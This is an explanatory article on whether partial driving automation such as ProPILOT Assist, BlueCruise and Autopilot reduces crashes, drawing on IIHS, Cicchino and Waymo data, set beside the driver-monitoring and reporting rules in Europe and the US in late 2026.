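Partial automation might reduce crashes if drivers supervised it well enough. The longest records come from Nissan and BMW cars, and researchers have changed how they interpret them. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, studies insurance claims. In an early bulletin, HLDI took the Nissan data as a sign that the company's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but called for more research.

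Later results were less favourable. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them, but Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with warnings and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

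Partial automation could prevent crashes without a noticeable drop in insurance claims. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US but had only 10% of the crashes. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, total crashes would fall by only 1%.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at types of crash that partial automation might prevent. For front-to-rear crashes, Rogues compared as follows with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features:

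| Equipment | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Going from 54% to 62% would be a further reduction of about 17%. But Cicchino found that the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use it. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so the cars or their drivers probably differed in some other way. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

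Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a BMW left its lane. She couldn't use the BMWs' front-to-rear crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking. Better braking may also explain the 25% fall in claims among BMWs with adaptive cruise control.

She also cites two studies of other makes. One found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. In the other, Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

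None of these studies had data on whether the system was on when each Nissan or BMW crashed, and newer systems may perform better than the ones in those older cars. The results also don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. If it prevents some crashes but drivers who supervise it inattentively cause about as many, the total will hardly change.

### Better supervision or no supervisor?

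Critics of partial automation argue that people are bad at supervising it, for the reasons Bainbridge set out. Better monitoring can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but her attention becomes harder to hold as the automation improves. These critics think engineers should either leave the driving to her or build a car that needs no supervisor. A company that builds such a car can no longer count on a driver to correct its software's mistakes.

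Waymo's record supports the critics so far. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis from outside the company, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

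The 68% reduction depends on a judgment about which crashes to count. During the study period, companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. If the researchers were too strict and the count should have been twice as high, the reduction would still be 36%.

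Defenders of supervised systems can reply that driverless cars operate in only a few cities, and that most people will be driving their own cars for years. Even with an imperfect supervisor, a supervised system only has to do better than the same person driving the same car without it.

Suppose a driver on her own has ten crashes per million hours. Partial automation would prevent six of them, but it also makes 20 mistakes in that time that would each cause a crash if she didn't catch it. If she catches 90% of the mistakes, she misses two, and the total falls from ten crashes to six. If she catches 70%, she misses six and the total is ten again, so below 70% she would be safer without the automation.

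Some evidence suggests that partial automation can prevent crashes. Cicchino cites research linking adaptive cruise control with longer following distances and less tailgating. In a study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions. These findings suggest smoother driving, but crash records don't yet show a matching fall in crashes.

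Emergency braking divides the work another way: the person drives while software monitors the road. This works better because software doesn't get bored and a driver who is steering has a reason to look at the road. Cicchino reports that collision warnings with emergency braking reduce the risk of rear-end crashes by up to 50%. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* describes a newer study of insurance claims, in which the largest additional reductions came with emergency braking that detects pedestrians and emergency braking for reversing.

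This weakens the claim that people have to accept the risks of supervising automation to get its safety benefits. A driver can have emergency braking without partial automation, which IIHS's president, David Harkey, calls "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The defenders could still be right about newer systems with better monitoring, but they would need crash data comparing those systems with similar cars driven by hand on the same roads.

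### What the rules require in late 2026

European and US rules differ most on driver monitoring. Older partial automation systems under UN Regulation 79 typically check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. For new approvals, UN Regulation 171 requires a system that detects when the driver's eyes leave the road, with head position as a fallback, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. A driver looking at the road may then take her hands off the wheel. Many cars still have the older kind of monitoring.

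The EU applies these UN rules when it approves cars. From July 2026, its General Safety Regulation requires all new cars, including those without partial automation, to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB investigators criticised an "overall lack of federal guidelines" for partial automation. They found that Ford let drivers use the system at excessive speeds and switch off automatic emergency braking while using it. Jalopnik reports that drivers could set the speed to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB recommended federal performance standards, better detection of distraction and changes to BlueCruise. It cannot require these measures itself, but NHTSA can.

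NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless vehicles and partial automation since 2021. A 2025 amendment brought the reporting threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers. But companies don't have to disclose how many miles their vehicles drive, and of the driverless operators IIHS studied, only Waymo did so voluntarily. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the other operators' vehicles crash per mile.

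Companies can also keep details from the public. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in federal filings in November, but redactions limited what anyone could learn about them. Land Line counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, and nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. A manufacturer may not even know about a crash, so the NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer automatically after any crash that the order covers.

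Federal rules regulate a vehicle's equipment much more than where or when it may drive itself, and NHTSA is now loosening the equipment rules. In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to remove unnecessary manual lighting controls from automated vehicles and standardise cyan identification lamps, which manufacturers could choose to fit.

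Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A state can separately restrict the conditions in which a car operates, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.
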